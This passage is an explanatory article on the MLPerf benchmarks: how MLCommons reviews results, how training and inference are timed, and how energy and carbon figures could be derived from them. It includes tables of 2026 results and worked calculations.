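# MLPerf: measuring the speed of machine learning systems, and how its results could report energy and carbon

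## What MLPerf is and the terms its results use

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks for machine learning systems. Each benchmark sets a task, such as training an image classifier to a given accuracy or answering questions with a given language model, and the result is how fast a particular combination of hardware and software performs it. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of chip makers, cloud companies, universities and start-ups, writes the rules and publishes the results. MLPerf began in 2018 as a measure of speed. Power measurement came later and is mostly optional.

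### Why a chip's specification is not enough

An accelerator is a chip built for machine learning arithmetic, such as a GPU. The headline number on its specification sheet is usually its peak rate, the operations per second it could do if all its arithmetic units were always busy, which they seldom are. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. If the model is too big for one chip, the chips also wait for each other.

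Software determines how much of that waiting a system can avoid. In April 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA reported that its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, delivered up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second on one MLPerf test as it had six months earlier. The hardware and its specification sheet had not changed. One technique, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, was to generate several tokens at once when there were too few requests to keep the chips busy.

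The gap also appears across the industry. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. Li calculated the estimate from chip sales and an index of chip performance rather than from timed runs. The index includes memory and communication between chips, which the raw figure leaves out.

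In training, even a measured processing rate can mislead. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Large clusters run efficiently when they process a large batch of images between updates to the model. ResNet-50 reached its target accuracy after about 64 passes through the data with batches of about 4,000 images, but it could need more than 80 passes with batches of 16,000, or about 30% more computation. This extra computation can offset part of the gain from processing more images per second. Low-precision arithmetic is also faster, but models trained with some number formats never reach the accuracy of full precision, and the shortfall may appear only after tens of passes. The founders of MLPerf concluded that they had to measure the time a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality.

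### From a meeting in 2018 to MLCommons

Engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley first met in February 2018, according to the timeline in MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles*. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) describes an early meeting where "everyone had doubts", partly because machine learning was a poorly understood random process running on very diverse machines. The group still launched the Training benchmark on 2 May. Schultz's *What is MLPerf?* repeats the comparison made at the time, "SPEC for ML". SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is an industry body that has published server benchmarks since the 1980s.

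Mattson and colleagues identify shortcomings in several earlier machine learning benchmarks. Baidu's DeepBench timed single operations, which takes little compute but is a poor guide to speed on a whole workload. Fathom timed whole models but ignored their accuracy. Stanford's DAWNBench timed how long training took to reach a quality threshold, a measure MLPerf adopted. But it let entrants change the model so freely that nobody could tell whether a faster result came from a better chip or a better training recipe.

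Google, Intel and NVIDIA appeared in the first Training results in December 2018. The first Inference results, for models already trained, followed in November 2019, and the first phone results in October 2020. On 3 December 2020 the group became a formal organisation, MLCommons. Clarke's *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf* reported that its founding board had representatives of Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and NVIDIA, and one Harvard professor. Most of these companies design or sell the machines that the benchmarks rank, so the benchmarks depend heavily on how the companies check each other.

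### How a result reaches publication

A server maker that wants a result in the Inference suite must belong to MLCommons or be a registered test partner. Under MLCommons' 2024 submission rules, it must register and start attending meetings at least eight weeks before the deadline. MLCommons supplies the load generator, a program that sends requests to the system under test and logs the responses. The chair releases the load generator's random seeds only a week before the deadline, which makes it hard to tune a system to a known sequence of requests. The company does one run for speed and one for accuracy, and then runs the compliance tests for the model it ran, which check for breaches of some of the rules.

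On the day of the deadline it uploads a description of the system, the code, the scripts that run it and the logs. Half an hour later every submitter receives a summary of everyone's results. Four weeks of work follow:

1. In the first week the submitters inspect each other's code. MLCommons ranks them by number of results and pairs neighbours in the ranking, so that everyone reviews at least one rival. An objection has to cite the offending lines and the rule they break.
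2. In the second week the accused company replies, and a review committee made up of the submitters and the working group chairs rules on each objection.
3. The third week is for repairs. If the committee rejects a fix, it can ask for the result to move to a less strict division or leave the round. Any submitter may still withdraw.
4. In the fourth week MLCommons publishes all the results, and the code, at the same moment.

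Review of training results has an extra step, in which a submitter may copy a rival's hyperparameters (settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate) and resubmit with nothing else changed. This is allowed because Mattson and colleagues wanted to compare systems rather than submitters' budgets for trying out settings.

The committee aims for "grudging consensus" and otherwise votes, with one vote per submitting company. Companies may vote on objections to their own results. According to the rules, this balances interests, because competitors inevitably sit on the committee too. The rules also list tie-breakers, the last of which is a random number generator. The committee may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%. Reviewers have full access to the code and a commercial reason to find faults in it, which is more than most academic referees have. The weakness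 is that deliberations and votes are confidential and that MLCommons eventually deletes the private repository that holds the objections. Outsiders can rerun the published code but cannot learn which complaints failed. Any MLCommons member can still challenge a result after publication.

MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* describes a new suite of the same name for language-model services. It promises rolling submissions instead of two fixed dates a year, so a company can advertise a figure before review is over. In November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) compared a verified Endpoints v1.0 result for the GB300 NVL72 with a provisional, still unverified result for its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

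### Divisions and categories

Every result in the established suites belongs to a division, which sets how much the submitter may change. In the closed division, which is meant for comparing systems, submitters may rewrite the code for their own hardware, but the model must stay mathematically equivalent to a reference version. The small changes allowed to the model vary by suite. In *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), for example, a closed entry may store a trained network's weights in fewer bits but may not retrain the network.

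In the open division, submitters keep the task but can change the model or the training method. This leaves room for new ideas, but open results generally cannot be compared directly with closed results or with each other, according to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019). Datacenter inference also has a network division, where requests reach the system over a network. Endpoints v1.0 has its own label, the "Standardized" division.

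A separate label, the availability category, tells a buyer whether the system is for sale:

- **Available** systems have a price, and at least one outside customer has already received or rented one.
- **Preview** systems are not yet on the market. The submitter promises to enter the system as available by the next round, or by the first round after 140 days if that is later, and to match the earlier performance. If it fails, MLCommons marks the preview result invalid.
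- **Research, development or internal** systems carry no such promise.

MLPerf gives no overall score. Mattson and colleagues argued that no set of weights for averaging the results would suit every user, and that an average would mean little when companies skip some of the tests, which MLPerf allows.

### The rules on using the name

MLCommons uses the MLPerf trademark to control what companies say about their results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require an advertisement to name the submitter, the benchmark and its version, and the system, with a footnote giving the division, the retrieval date and the result's identifier. For example, the footnote in NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists Inference v6.1, closed division, retrieved on 16 September 2026, entries 6.1-0106, 6.1-0073 and 6.1-0074. A company may not compare an MLPerf result with a figure from outside MLPerf or from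 an incompatible version. A company that breaks the rules has three business days to take the material down, and MLCommons can bar it from future submissions.

A number calculated from a verified result does not itself count as verified. When the cloud company CoreWeave advertised an Endpoints v0.7 result in July 2026, it could call the system's total of 441,740 tokens per second verified, but it labelled the per-GPU figure of 6,496 "unverified".

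The rule on power is stricter. A submitter may publish performance per watt only if it measured that system's power with MLPerf Power, MLCommons' own method. It may not divide by the chip's rated power or any other substitute. This prevents some calculations that would overstate efficiency, but it also means that a result without a power measurement cannot support any official statement about efficiency. Endpoints has allowed a different kind of comparison, which NVIDIA used in November: throughput per kilowatt of provisioned power, the power set aside for a system whether or not the system draws it.

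### The suites

MLCommons also runs suites for storage, cars and scientific supercomputing, but the suites below matter most for speed and energy. The entries about power are based on EE World's *What are the different MLPerf benchmarks from MLCommons?* and on *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024), which describes the measurement method.

| Suite | What it measures | Power result |
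|---|---|---|
| Training | Time to train a model to a target quality | Optional |
| Inference: Datacenter | Work per second from a trained model, within limits on delay and accuracy | Optional |
| Inference: Edge | Delay or work per second on smaller systems outside data centres | Optional |
| Mobile | Delay and work per second on phones | None |
| Tiny | Delay and accuracy of very small networks on microcontrollers | Optional |
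| Client | Speed of language models on personal computers | Outside the 2024 power method |
| Endpoints | Throughput and responsiveness of a language-model service at different loads | A figure in kilowatts, in v1.0 |

### Power, energy and carbon

Power is the rate at which a system uses energy, in watts. Energy is the total it uses, in joules or kilowatt-hours; one watt for one second is one joule, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. For any run:

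energy = average power × time

For a system that turns out a steady stream of results, it is handier to work per output:

joules per output = watts ÷ outputs per second

Energy efficiency is the inverse, useful output per joule, and it equals throughput per watt.

Suppose a hypothetical System A generates 10,000 tokens per second and draws 8,000 watts on average, while a hypothetical System B generates 6,000 tokens per second and draws 3,000 watts. To generate 36 million tokens, A takes an hour and uses 8 kilowatt-hours, or 0.8 joules per token. B takes an hour and forty minutes and uses 5 kilowatt-hours, or 0.5 joules per token. A speed benchmark would rank A well ahead, but its result would not show that A used 60% more energy for the same work.

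Real systems behave this way too. In training results for the language model Llama 2 70B, Tschand and colleagues found that using 64 times as many accelerators cut training time by 93% and multiplied energy use by 3.8. By the first equation, average power must have risen roughly 54-fold. Whether the time saved justifies the extra energy depends on what that time is worth, but a benchmark that reports only time doesn't show how much energy was added.

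An energy figure also needs a measurement boundary, the list of parts whose energy is counted. The boundary might include only the accelerator, the whole server, the server and the network switches, or the entire data centre. Tschand and colleagues point out that a meter on an air-cooled server counts the power its fans draw, whereas liquid cooling can draw much of its power elsewhere in the building. A liquid-cooled machine may therefore look better than an equally efficient air-cooled one only because of where the meter is placed. Tschand and colleagues leave the measurement of cooling power to future work.

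The usual correction for a building's energy overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. Because PUE is an average over the whole site, it is an approximation for any single machine.

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, measured in grams of CO2 equivalent. CO2 equivalent is the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as the gases emitted. Multiplying a system's energy by PUE and by carbon intensity gives the emissions from running it. This excludes embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware and the building.

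If both invented systems run at a PUE of 1.2 on electricity with emissions of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, A's job emits 3.84 kilograms and B's emits 2.4. If A instead runs at a site with the same PUE and electricity at 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, its job emits 0.96 kilograms, less than half of B's, although A still uses more energy.

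## Training: how long a system takes to reach a target quality

An MLPerf Training result is the time, in minutes, that a system took to train a given model on given data until the model reached a fixed score on examples kept out of training. Operations per second would take far less time to measure, since a few seconds of steady running would be enough, but a submitter can raise that figure without finishing the job any sooner. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* says the easiest way to do this is to increase the batch size, which can add to the total work, as it does with ResNet-50.

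Time to train also includes work that has little to do with arithmetic, so it can reveal faults that a count of operations per second during training would miss. *Technical Dive into AMD MLPerf Training v5.1 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2025) describes one such fault at the chip maker AMD. Each accuracy check during training was taking 15 minutes because the software started too many processes to load a small amount of data. With fewer processes, a check took three minutes.

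A system tuned to reach a target quality quickly could in principle produce a model that scores well on the test examples and badly on anything else. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) tested for this problem in entries to DAWNBench, the Stanford benchmark from which MLPerf took its metric. It found that models tuned for speed generalised nearly as well as models trained in standard ways.

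### From reference model to published time

Each test starts from a reference implementation, a working program that defines the model and the training procedure. It is deliberately unoptimised, so its speed is not a meaningful measure of performance. Closed-division entries must match its mathematics and use the same data. In the Llama 3.1 8B test, for example, all entrants train on part of C4, a public collection of web text, and check progress on the same 1,024 validation sequences, which total about 8.4 million tokens.

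The designers of a test set its quality target by running the reference implementation. Mattson and colleagues chose targets slightly below the best published scores, so that every framework could reach them reliably. Easier targets would have taken less computation to reach, but they would have allowed shortcuts that damage the finished model. They would also have made the times vary more between runs. In five ResNet-50 runs that differed only in random seed, accuracy fluctuated much more in the first 30 passes through the data than later. The target for a language model is usually a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

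Submitters may change only listed hyperparameters. Batch size has to be one of them, because a cluster of a thousand chips needs bigger batches than a single server does, and other settings have to move with it. In the Llama 3.1 8B test there are three: batch size, learning rate and the number of warm-up samples, the examples over which the learning rate climbs to its full value. For the DeepSeek-V3 test, MLCommons (2026) ties two of the settings together:

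learning rate = 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × √(batch size ÷ 16,384)

A result from the server maker HPE illustrates how much these limits matter. In the open division of v6.0, HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on one GB300 rack in 475 minutes. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, HPE reports that a shorter warm-up cut this to 158 minutes, and that also using a smaller batch cut it to 50. That is a 9.5-fold speedup on the same hardware, several times what a new generation of chips usually brings. If submitters to the closed division could change any setting, the benchmark would largely rank them by their skill at choosing settings.

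The clock starts when the system first touches any training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target. The founding rules leave three things out:

- starting up the cluster, which depends on the operator's habits and on the queue for the machine
- up to 20 minutes of creating and compiling the model
- converting the data once into a convenient file format

Processing that normally happens during training, such as cropping images at random, must be timed. Mattson and colleagues excluded compilation from the measured time because public datasets are small, so compilation would take up much of a ten-minute benchmark but almost none of a real job that lasts weeks. Their reasoning is sound, but the untimed preparation for a two-minute run may take longer than the run.

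Training is partly random, so the same system takes a different time on each run. Submitters therefore repeat the run a set number of times, discard the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. Dell's list for the v3.0 round has minimums of 40 runs for a medical imaging test, five or ten for most others, and three for the large language model, which leaves only the middle run to count. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* gives the remaining uncertainty as very roughly 2.5% either way for imaging tests and 5% for the others. Small leads are therefore weak evidence that one system is faster. When AMD (2026) reported that its MI355X came within 5% of NVIDIA's B200 on one v6.0 test and within 6% on another, the gaps were about the size of this uncertainty.

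The last check is for lucky runs and hidden changes to the training method. If an entry reaches the target after seeing fewer examples than the reference needed with the same settings, either its random seeds were lucky or its training procedure is not equivalent to the reference. MLCommons has the designers of each new test run the reference at three or more batch sizes, from small to very large, and record how quickly it converges at each. Dell describes these reference convergence points as a lower bound that a valid entry must not beat. MLCommons also describes a milder remedy, which is to normalise the result to the expected number of passes over the training data. Suppose the reference needs ten passes and an entry takes nine passes and 18 minutes. The published time would be 20 minutes, which credits the submitter for the speed of each pass but not for needing fewer passes.

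### What the large-model tests train

For its best v6.0 result, CoreWeave continued training an already trained model for a short time. It announced the result under the headline "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes".

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. A router sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The test starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained weights. MLCommons found that if the experts began the test with uneven loads, the imbalance lasted for about half of the timed period, unlike in most of a real training run. The test splits text into tokens differently from the original model, which made the imbalance worse. MLCommons therefore trained the checkpoint for another 50 steps to even out the loads. Submitters start from that adjusted copy and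 train until the loss falls to 3.6.

The test covers only a short stretch of training. NVIDIA reports that each GB300 GPU processes 6,338 tokens per second on this model, and 1,024 of those GPUs finished the test in about eight minutes in v6.1, which comes to roughly 3 billion tokens. The smallest batch the rules allow is 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so at that size the whole test is about 50 updates to the model. This estimate is rough because the rate and the time come from different software versions. By comparison, NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes production runs that last weeks or months.

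Two smaller language-model tests, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, start from random weights and cover early training, when the loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Submitters therefore don't have to download a large checkpoint or convert it from one framework to another. In the Llama 2 70B test, submitters fine-tune the model to summarise government reports. They use a method called LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model.

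MLCommons chooses short stretches of training to keep the benchmark affordable. The times are good for comparing systems on the same work, but multiplying one by a chip's rental price does not give the cost of training DeepSeek-V3.

### The June 2026 round, v6.0

MLCommons (2026) published the v6.0 results on 16 June. Twenty-four organisations submitted 95 different systems with 13 kinds of accelerator, and 60% of the systems had more than one server. The round had more than twice as many cloud systems as v5.1 six months earlier. It also added two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B. The suite had none before, although most major language models of the previous two years used this design. GPT-OSS 20B is small enough to train on a single server with eight GPUs.

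NVIDIA's chips were fastest on all seven tests. NVIDIA retrieved the times below from MLCommons' results table on the day of publication. The last column is the time multiplied by the number of GPUs, a crude measure of the computing resources each run used.

| Test | What the system trains | Minutes | GPUs | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Language model, from an adjusted checkpoint | 2.02 | 8,192 | 16,500 |
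| Llama 3.1 405B | Language model, pretraining | 7.07 | 8,192 | 57,900 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Language model, from random weights | 7.43 | 512 | 3,800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model, from random weights | 4.46 | 1,024 | 4,570 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Language model, fine-tuning | 0.40 | 512 | 205 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 17.1 | 512 | 8,760 |
| DLRM-DCNv2 | Recommendation system | 0.67 | 64 | 43 |

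Two DeepSeek-V3 runs used 8,192 GPUs. CoreWeave's run, on the newer GB300 systems, set the record of 2.02 minutes, while NVIDIA's own run used GB200 systems. NVIDIA's announcements seem inconsistent about the record, since some passages credit GB200 racks and others GB300 racks. Microsoft's Azure also used 8,192 GPUs in GB200 racks, but for Llama 3.1 405B.

### The November 2026 round, v6.1

The v6.1 round added NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA (2026) compared it with the GB300 rack, using equal numbers of GPUs on each test. Vera Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests, where it also had the fastest times in the round. A much larger cluster of the older GB300 racks, with 10,240 GPUs, had the fastest time on DeepSeek-V3. Azure ran the same number of GPUs in GB200 racks.

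Google (2026) published ten results, some on NVIDIA GPUs and some on Ironwood, the seventh generation of its own TPU accelerators. In v6.0 it had entered only the DeepSeek-V3 test.

The suite's seven tests no longer included Llama 3.1 405B, which had needed more GPU time than any other test in v6.0. A newer recommendation model replaced DLRM-DCNv2, and a new reinforcement-learning test used Qwen 3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. The test uses GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and training favours those that score better than the group's average, so a system has to generate text quickly as well as update weights quickly. It took about ten minutes with 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs. The suite's previous reinforcement-learning test, in which a model learned Go by playing itself, last appeared in v2.1.

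### What a faster time costs in GPU-minutes

Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, gives a scaling example from v6.1. On DeepSeek-V3, going from 256 Vera Rubin GPUs to 1,024 cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, at about 97% efficiency. Scaling efficiency is the speedup divided by the growth in the number of GPUs:

speedup = 4 × 0.97 = 3.88

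new time = 16 ÷ 3.88 = 4.12 minutes

The small run used 256 GPUs for 16 minutes, or 4,096 GPU-minutes, and the large run used 1,024 GPUs for 4.12 minutes, or about 4,220 GPU-minutes. The large run finished in about a quarter of the time but used 3% more GPU time for the same result. If each GPU drew the same average power in both runs, the large run would also have used about 3% more energy, but confirming that would require power measurements.

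Few clusters scale so well. Cisco reported 76–80% efficiency in v6.0 when it doubled the number of GPUs on language-model pretraining. CoreWeave's DeepSeek-V3 runs took 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 on 4,096 and 2.02 on 8,192. CoreWeave called this scaling "near-linear", but with four times as many GPUs the job ran only 2.7 times as fast, an efficiency of 69%. The largest run used 46% more GPU time than the smallest.

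CoreWeave started from a cluster eight times the size of NVIDIA's, which explains at least part of the difference. At the minimum batch size, each GPU processes 60 sequences between updates in a 256-GPU cluster but fewer than two in an 8,192-GPU cluster, so GPUs in the larger cluster do less work before they have to exchange results. The DAWNBench analysis had already found early entries in which this communication took more than half the time, and it found much the same in MLPerf's first round.

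### How far the rankings can be trusted

Vendors tune heavily for these tests. For v6.0, NVIDIA's engineers moved the entire training step onto the GPU, so that it no longer waited for the server's main processor, and merged operations to access memory less often. Together, the changes increased training speed by 93% for GPT-OSS 20B and by just over 8% for DeepSeek-V3. A customer with a different model and no such team might get much lower performance from the same machine.

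The code behind MLPerf submissions is public, and there is decent evidence that improvements to it spread. Ten of AMD's partners submitted v6.0 results on its chips, and their results on the two main language-model tests were within 6% of AMD's own. Mattson and colleagues reported that the best 16-chip results became 1.3 times faster on average between the first two rounds, on unchanged hardware. They attributed some of this to rule changes but believed that much of it had gone into software that everyone uses. This is reassuring for customers who train something close to a benchmark model, but other customers can't learn from it how the machine performs before the tuning.

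Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California asks vendors for an untuned result. Its *Benchmark Overview* includes MLPerf's Llama 3.1 405B test with a baseline category for "out-of-the-box" performance, in which vendors may not modify the code except for limited changes if it cannot otherwise run on their hardware. Published next to a tuned result, a figure like this would show how much of the speed came from the vendor's tuning.

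Number formats are a harder case. In v5.1 NVIDIA submitted only results that used FP4, a 4-bit format that is faster but less precise than the common 8-bit ones. AMD stayed with 8 bits and objected that FP4 was not ready for production, because runs often had to switch back to 8 bits partway through to reach the target. Seven months later AMD entered v6.0 with its own FP4 recipe, which it called production-ready. Pavan Yalamanchili, a co-chair of the working group, replied to the wider concern that every entry has to meet the accuracy threshold, whatever format it uses.

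That reply was more convincing when the tests trained whole models. Low precision can do damage that appears only late in training, which a test of about 50 updates cannot show. Better evidence for FP4 comes from outside MLPerf. NVIDIA says it used its version of the format to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model.

Companies also choose which tests to enter. In v6.0, AMD itself entered three of the seven and Google entered one. Neither entered Llama 3.1 405B, on which NVIDIA's chips set the record. Choosing tests also lets companies make selective claims. AMD wrote that a 512-GPU run by Oracle "matched the scale of NVIDIA's largest MLPerf Training submission", but this was true only of FLUX.1, since NVIDIA used 8,192 GPUs on DeepSeek-V3 in the same round.

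Companies can have good reasons to skip a test. Some chips target only certain applications, and some models cannot train at the batch sizes that the largest clusters need. Google said it chose DeepSeek-V3 because its customers use models of that kind. Requiring companies to enter every test would probably drive out small submitters such as tiny corp, which entered one model on single servers. A missing result leaves a buyer without a comparison, and the buyer may reasonably wonder why, but it is not evidence that the chip is slow.

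Differences in system size mislead casual readers most. The fastest FLUX.1 time rose from 12.5 minutes in v5.1, according to NVIDIA, to 17.1 minutes in v6.0, but the earlier run used 1,152 GPUs and the later one 512, so total GPU time fell by 39%. Farrell, one of the organisers of MLPerf's supercomputing suite, said in HPCwire's *MLPerf Debuts HPC Training Benchmark with Small but Impressive List of Participants* (2020) that the results do not give a strict ranking and need to be read with each system's scale in mind.

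The results table lists the number of accelerators, so readers can calculate GPU-minutes. But a GPU-minute on a Vera Rubin is not equivalent to one on an older or smaller chip, and its price and power draw vary. Mattson and colleagues considered using cost or power to measure scale, but found that neither worked across cloud machines, purchased machines and prototypes. They published processor counts instead and planned a specification for measuring the power of on-premises systems.

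## Inference: how many requests a system serves within limits on delay and accuracy

Training speed is the time a model takes to reach its target. Inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, has no such end point, and its speed depends on how the requests arrive. A company summarising a million documents overnight can keep its chips busy and ignore the delay on any one document, but a chatbot's users arrive at random moments and may leave if the reply is slow. MLPerf Inference therefore fixes the pattern of requests, the lowest acceptable accuracy and, where delay matters, the longest acceptable delay, and then measures speed.

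### How the load generator runs a test

All submitters use the same load generator. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference LoadGen python bindings* describes two pieces of code that each submitter writes to connect to it. One is the query sample library, which supplies the inputs, such as images or prompts. The other passes queries to the system under test. A run goes like this:

1. The sample library loads inputs into memory before timing starts.
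2. The load generator picks inputs at random and sends them on the schedule that the scenario sets.
3. The submitter's code notifies the load generator each time the system finishes a sample.
4. The load generator works out the delays and the score from its own record of the times.

In the separate accuracy run, the load generator writes the answers to a log, and a script from the test's designers scores them. Except in the network division, requests don't cross a network, so a remote user would wait somewhat longer than the measured delay.

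### The scenarios

The table follows the definitions in MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, with the interactive scenario added.

| Scenario | How queries arrive | Limit on delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All at once, at least 24,576 samples | None | Samples or tokens per second |
| Server | At random times, one sample each | Varies by test; 99% of queries must meet it | Highest load within the limit |
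| Interactive | As in server | Tighter than in server | As in server |
| Single stream | One sample at a time, each sent when the last is finished | None | Delay that 90% of queries stay within |
| Multiple stream | Eight samples at a time, each group sent when the last is finished | None | Delay that 99% of queries stay within |

In the server scenario, the submitter chooses an average arrival rate, and the load generator spaces the queries by a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random arrivals. At an average of ten queries a second, for example, 15 or more arrive in about one second out of twelve. A system therefore needs spare capacity for bursts. If more than 1% of queries exceed the delay limit, the run fails and the submitter has to try a lower rate.

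Measuring the slowest 1% takes many queries, because with only a thousand, the result would depend on about ten slow ones. The general definition of the server scenario requires 270,336 queries, enough to estimate the share of late queries to within about 0.05 percentage points.

Single stream suits a device that handles one input at a time, and multiple stream suits a device with several inputs, such as a vehicle with several cameras. Edge systems that enter the image classification test must run single stream, multiple stream and offline. A 3D object detection test for cars uses single stream, but its score is the delay that 99.9% of queries stay within, presumably because a rare slow result matters more in a moving car. The datacenter suite also uses single stream, for the text-to-video model Wan 2.2. In v6.0 (April 2026), the fastest system took 21 seconds to make one video.

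### Delay limits for language models

One limit on total delay would work badly for a chatbot, since a long answer takes longer than a short one and the user starts reading before it is complete. MLPerf therefore sets two limits. NVIDIA's *Speed Demon* defines time to first token (TTFT) as the wait before a user begins to see a response. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between tokens after that:

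TPOT = (total time − TTFT) ÷ (number of output tokens − 1)

The two limits constrain different stages of the work. The system first processes the whole prompt, which largely determines TTFT, and then writes the answer a token at a time, which determines TPOT. NVIDIA lists these limits for the v6.0 tests:

| Model | Server: TTFT, TPOT | Interactive: TTFT, TPOT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 s, 80 ms | 1.5 s, 15 ms |
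| GPT-OSS 120B | 3 s, 80 ms | 2 s, 20 ms |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 s, 175 ms | 4.5 s, 80 ms |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 s, 200 ms | 0.45 s, 40 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 s, 100 ms | 0.5 s, 30 ms |

For GPT-OSS, MLCommons (2026) gives the interactive TPOT as 15 ms rather than 20.

An answer of 1,000 tokens from DeepSeek-R1 could take up to 82 seconds at the server limits and up to 16.5 seconds at the interactive limits. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before its answer, so a user may have to wait for thousands of tokens of little interest. Llama 3.1 405B has the longest TTFT limits because its test includes very long prompts. MLCommons chose the model's server limits as a compromise between long-context processing and usability.

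According to Business Wire, MLCommons introduced the interactive scenario in v5.0 (April 2025) for Llama 2 70B, with chatbots, reasoning models and agents in mind. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that the next round extended the scenario to more models and added DeepSeek-R1 to the benchmark. The interactive test of DeepSeek-R1 came in v6.0.

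### One rack, three scores

NVIDIA's v6.0 results for DeepSeek-R1 on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, show how much the limits matter:

| Scenario | Tokens per second | Per GPU | Share of offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 486,141 | 6,752 | 100% |
| Server | 336,106 | 4,668 | 69% |
| Interactive | 240,318 | 3,338 | 49% |

Most of the difference comes from batching. Each time a GPU fetches the model's weights from memory, it can use them to produce the next token of every answer in progress. A batch of 400 answers yields 400 tokens per round, while a batch of 50 yields fewer tokens but takes less time, so each user gets the next token sooner. Offline, the submitter can make batches as big as memory allows. In tests that limit TPOT, batches may have to be smaller, and the system cannot always fill them because requests arrive at random.

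The limits also give a rough ceiling on how many answers the rack can write at once:

answers in progress ≤ tokens per second × TPOT limit

server: 336,106 × 0.080 ≈ 26,900, or about 370 per GPU

interactive: 240,318 × 0.015 ≈ 3,600, or about 50 per GPU

If both runs came close to their limits, the rack served about a seventh as many users in interactive mode, but served each one more than five times as fast. Total output fell by only 28%. NVIDIA's engineers limited the loss partly by running the two stages on separate GPUs, so they could tune each stage, and partly by spreading the model's experts across more GPUs, so each GPU had fewer weights to fetch.

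A small server cannot spread the experts across as many GPUs. With eight B300 GPUs, a newer chip than the GB200, the best offline result was 70,326 tokens per second and the best interactive result was 4,935, or 7% of the offline rate. These came from two different servers with the same chips, so tuning may explain part of the gap. Per GPU, the B300 server was 30% faster than the GB200 rack offline, but the rack was more than five times as fast in interactive mode, which is the better guide for someone buying a machine to run a chatbot.

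Some models lose less speed when responses must be fast. On Llama 3.1 405B, which has an interactive limit of 80 ms per token, the same GB200 rack kept 91% of its offline speed. On GPT-OSS 120B, the best v6.0 server result was about 5% higher than the best offline result, on the same type of rack from the same submitter, even though offline has no delay limit and should be the upper bound. Submitters tune each scenario separately, which may explain differences of a few per cent.

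NVIDIA's DeepSeek-R1 system processed 40% as many tokens per second per GPU in interactive mode as it did offline. The summary table in NVIDIA's announcement gives only the totals, which were 2,494,310 tokens per second offline and 1,555,110 in server mode, both on 288 GPUs, and 250,634 in interactive mode on 72 GPUs. The total fell tenfold from offline to interactive mode partly because the interactive result used a quarter as many GPUs.

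### Accuracy targets

Storing weights in fewer bits makes a model faster and usually a little less accurate. MLPerf permits this if the model still reaches a target accuracy, usually 99% of the score of the reference version, which runs at 16 or 32 bits. For DeepSeek-R1, the reference answers 81.9% of the questions correctly, so an entry must reach 81.1%. On a set of 4,388 questions, that allows about 36 more wrong answers than the reference gives.

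Some tests also have a stricter target of 99.9% of the reference model's accuracy, for users who can accept almost no loss. On Llama 2 70B, the reference model scores 44.43 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and the stricter target allows a drop of only 0.04 points. A submitter can still use a very compact number format if it meets the accuracy target. In v6.0, AMD ran Llama 2 70B with 4-bit weights.

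The language-model tests also check answer length. Llama 2 70B must produce at least 90% as many tokens per answer as the reference, and Llama 3.1 405B must produce between 90% and 110% as many. Very short answers would let a system serve more requests. Long answers could also raise the score, because the work of processing each prompt would be spread over more output tokens.

The GPT-OSS benchmark uses different data to test speed and accuracy. In the speed run, the model summarises medical articles at low reasoning effort, with prompts averaging 5,000 tokens and answers averaging 1,250. The accuracy run uses hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. This makes the accuracy test demanding without requiring very long chains of reasoning in the timed run. However, an entry could pass the accuracy test and still write worse summaries, which its accuracy score would not show.

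### Compliance tests

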